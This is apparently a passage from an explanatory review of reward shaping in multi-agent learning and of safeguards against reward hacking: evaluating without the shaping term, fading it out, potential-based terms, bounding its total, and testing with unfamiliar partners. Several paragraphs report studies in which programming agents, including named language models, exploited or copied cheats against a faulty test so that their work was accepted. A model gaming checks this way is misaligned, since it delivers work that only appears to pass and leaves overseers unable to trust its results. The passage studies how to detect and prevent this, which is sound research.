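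Detection is also the hardest part to carry over to a real market. The simulation contains each trader's true value, so it can flag any bid that differs from that value by more than a tolerance ε. A real organiser asks for bids because it does not know the true values. Even in the simulation, a trader can misreport its value by less than ε without being flagged. The proof also considers only one liar at a time, so it does not rule out collusion like that between firms B and C.

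### Scoring on the original objective

The most direct safeguard is to train on the shaped reward and evaluate the result without it, as Urgun and Gungor do when they choose between reward programs. Wang and colleagues likewise removed the shortage penalties from the scores in their second supply-chain study.

This check is only as good as the objective it uses. In Vaid's experiments, the faulty test helped determine which work the system accepted, so counting accepted solutions would have ranked the cheats highest. Hu and colleagues could see the difference because they had a stricter check that was not part of the reward. If a designer starts using such a check in training, or to choose among hundreds of candidates, the learners or the selection process can exploit its weaknesses too.

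In Hu and colleagues' experiments, reviewing individual pieces of work reduced the number of hacks delivered, whether the programming agent reviewed its own work or a separate agent did, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Fading the shaping out

If a shaping term is only there to guide early learning, the designer can reduce it to zero before training ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a more flexible version in which a function z raises or lowers the weight of the shaping term F in each situation:

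$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,F(s,a)$$

In the cyclist example, going forward and back yields 3z − 2, so the loop loses reward once z falls below 2/3, well before the bonus disappears.

The cyclist still has to discover a better behavior. By then it may explore very little and have almost no experience of the goal, so it could take a long time to abandon a habit that no longer earns reward. With several learners, the habit can also be a poor equilibrium, where no agent has a reason to change its behavior on its own, even after the shaping ends.

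Fading out the shaping term is the wrong safeguard when that term is what makes cooperation worthwhile. The players in Baumann and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma went back to defecting when the planner was switched off. Similarly, a warehouse agent that kept learning while its feedback faded to zero would go back to ordering nothing, because that is cheapest.

### Potential-based terms and limits on size

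Potential-based terms avoid both the cyclist's loop and the cooks' contest because they leave every agent's best replies unchanged, but they still influence which equilibrium a team reaches. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko tested shaping in a simulated soccer exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. Shaping changed how long the players took to settle on a joint policy and how well they finally played, sometimes for the worse. Potential-based terms also cannot help when the original rewards are the problem, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

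A designer who needs some other term can limit its size, as Urgun and Gungor do by clipping the output of every reward program. The limit should apply to the total over a game, because small bonuses can add up. The cyclist's bonus of 3 is small next to a prize of 100, but an agent that collects it repeatedly can earn more than the prize.

Limiting the total shaping reward gives a simple guarantee for a single agent. If the shaping rewards in a game always add up to between −B and B, the best policy under the shaped reward scores at most 2B below the best possible on the original reward, because shaping cannot make up for a larger loss. A limit of 0.1 per step in a 400-step game gives B = 40, so if soups are worth 20 each, the agent could still end up four soups short of the best result.

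The guarantee is weaker for a team. In the onion example, each cook could gain a bonus of only 3 by grabbing, and each cook who did so reduced the team's reward by 2. If ten cooks faced the same choice, the team could lose 20, even though no cook's bonus changed by more than 3. The designer would have to make each cook's possible gain smaller than the harm that cook can do, which requires knowing the size of that harm.

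### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can learn coordination patterns that fail with new teammates. Urgun and Gungor point to a body of research on this problem. Swapping in a different partner can expose such patterns. Bakker and colleagues similarly swapped partners and found that their agents' help was conditional.

Vaid argues that tests of frontier models should let them see other agents' graded work, because a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat in nearly every case alongside an agent that cheats successfully. A designer could add a teammate that exploits the shaping term, or a trader that always bids too high, and measure whether the other agents copy it.

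A test's result can depend on the choice of partners. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats readily, while GPT-5.5 rarely did. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The model versions, tasks and cheats all differed, so passing one test would have been a poor predictor of passing the other.

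An agent can also score badly with new partners when nothing is wrong with its reward. For example, a beer-game agent trained with base-stock players may do badly with people who over-react, because the best response to them is different. Training a second agent without the shaping term and testing it with the same new partners would help distinguish this cause from a fault in the shaped reward.
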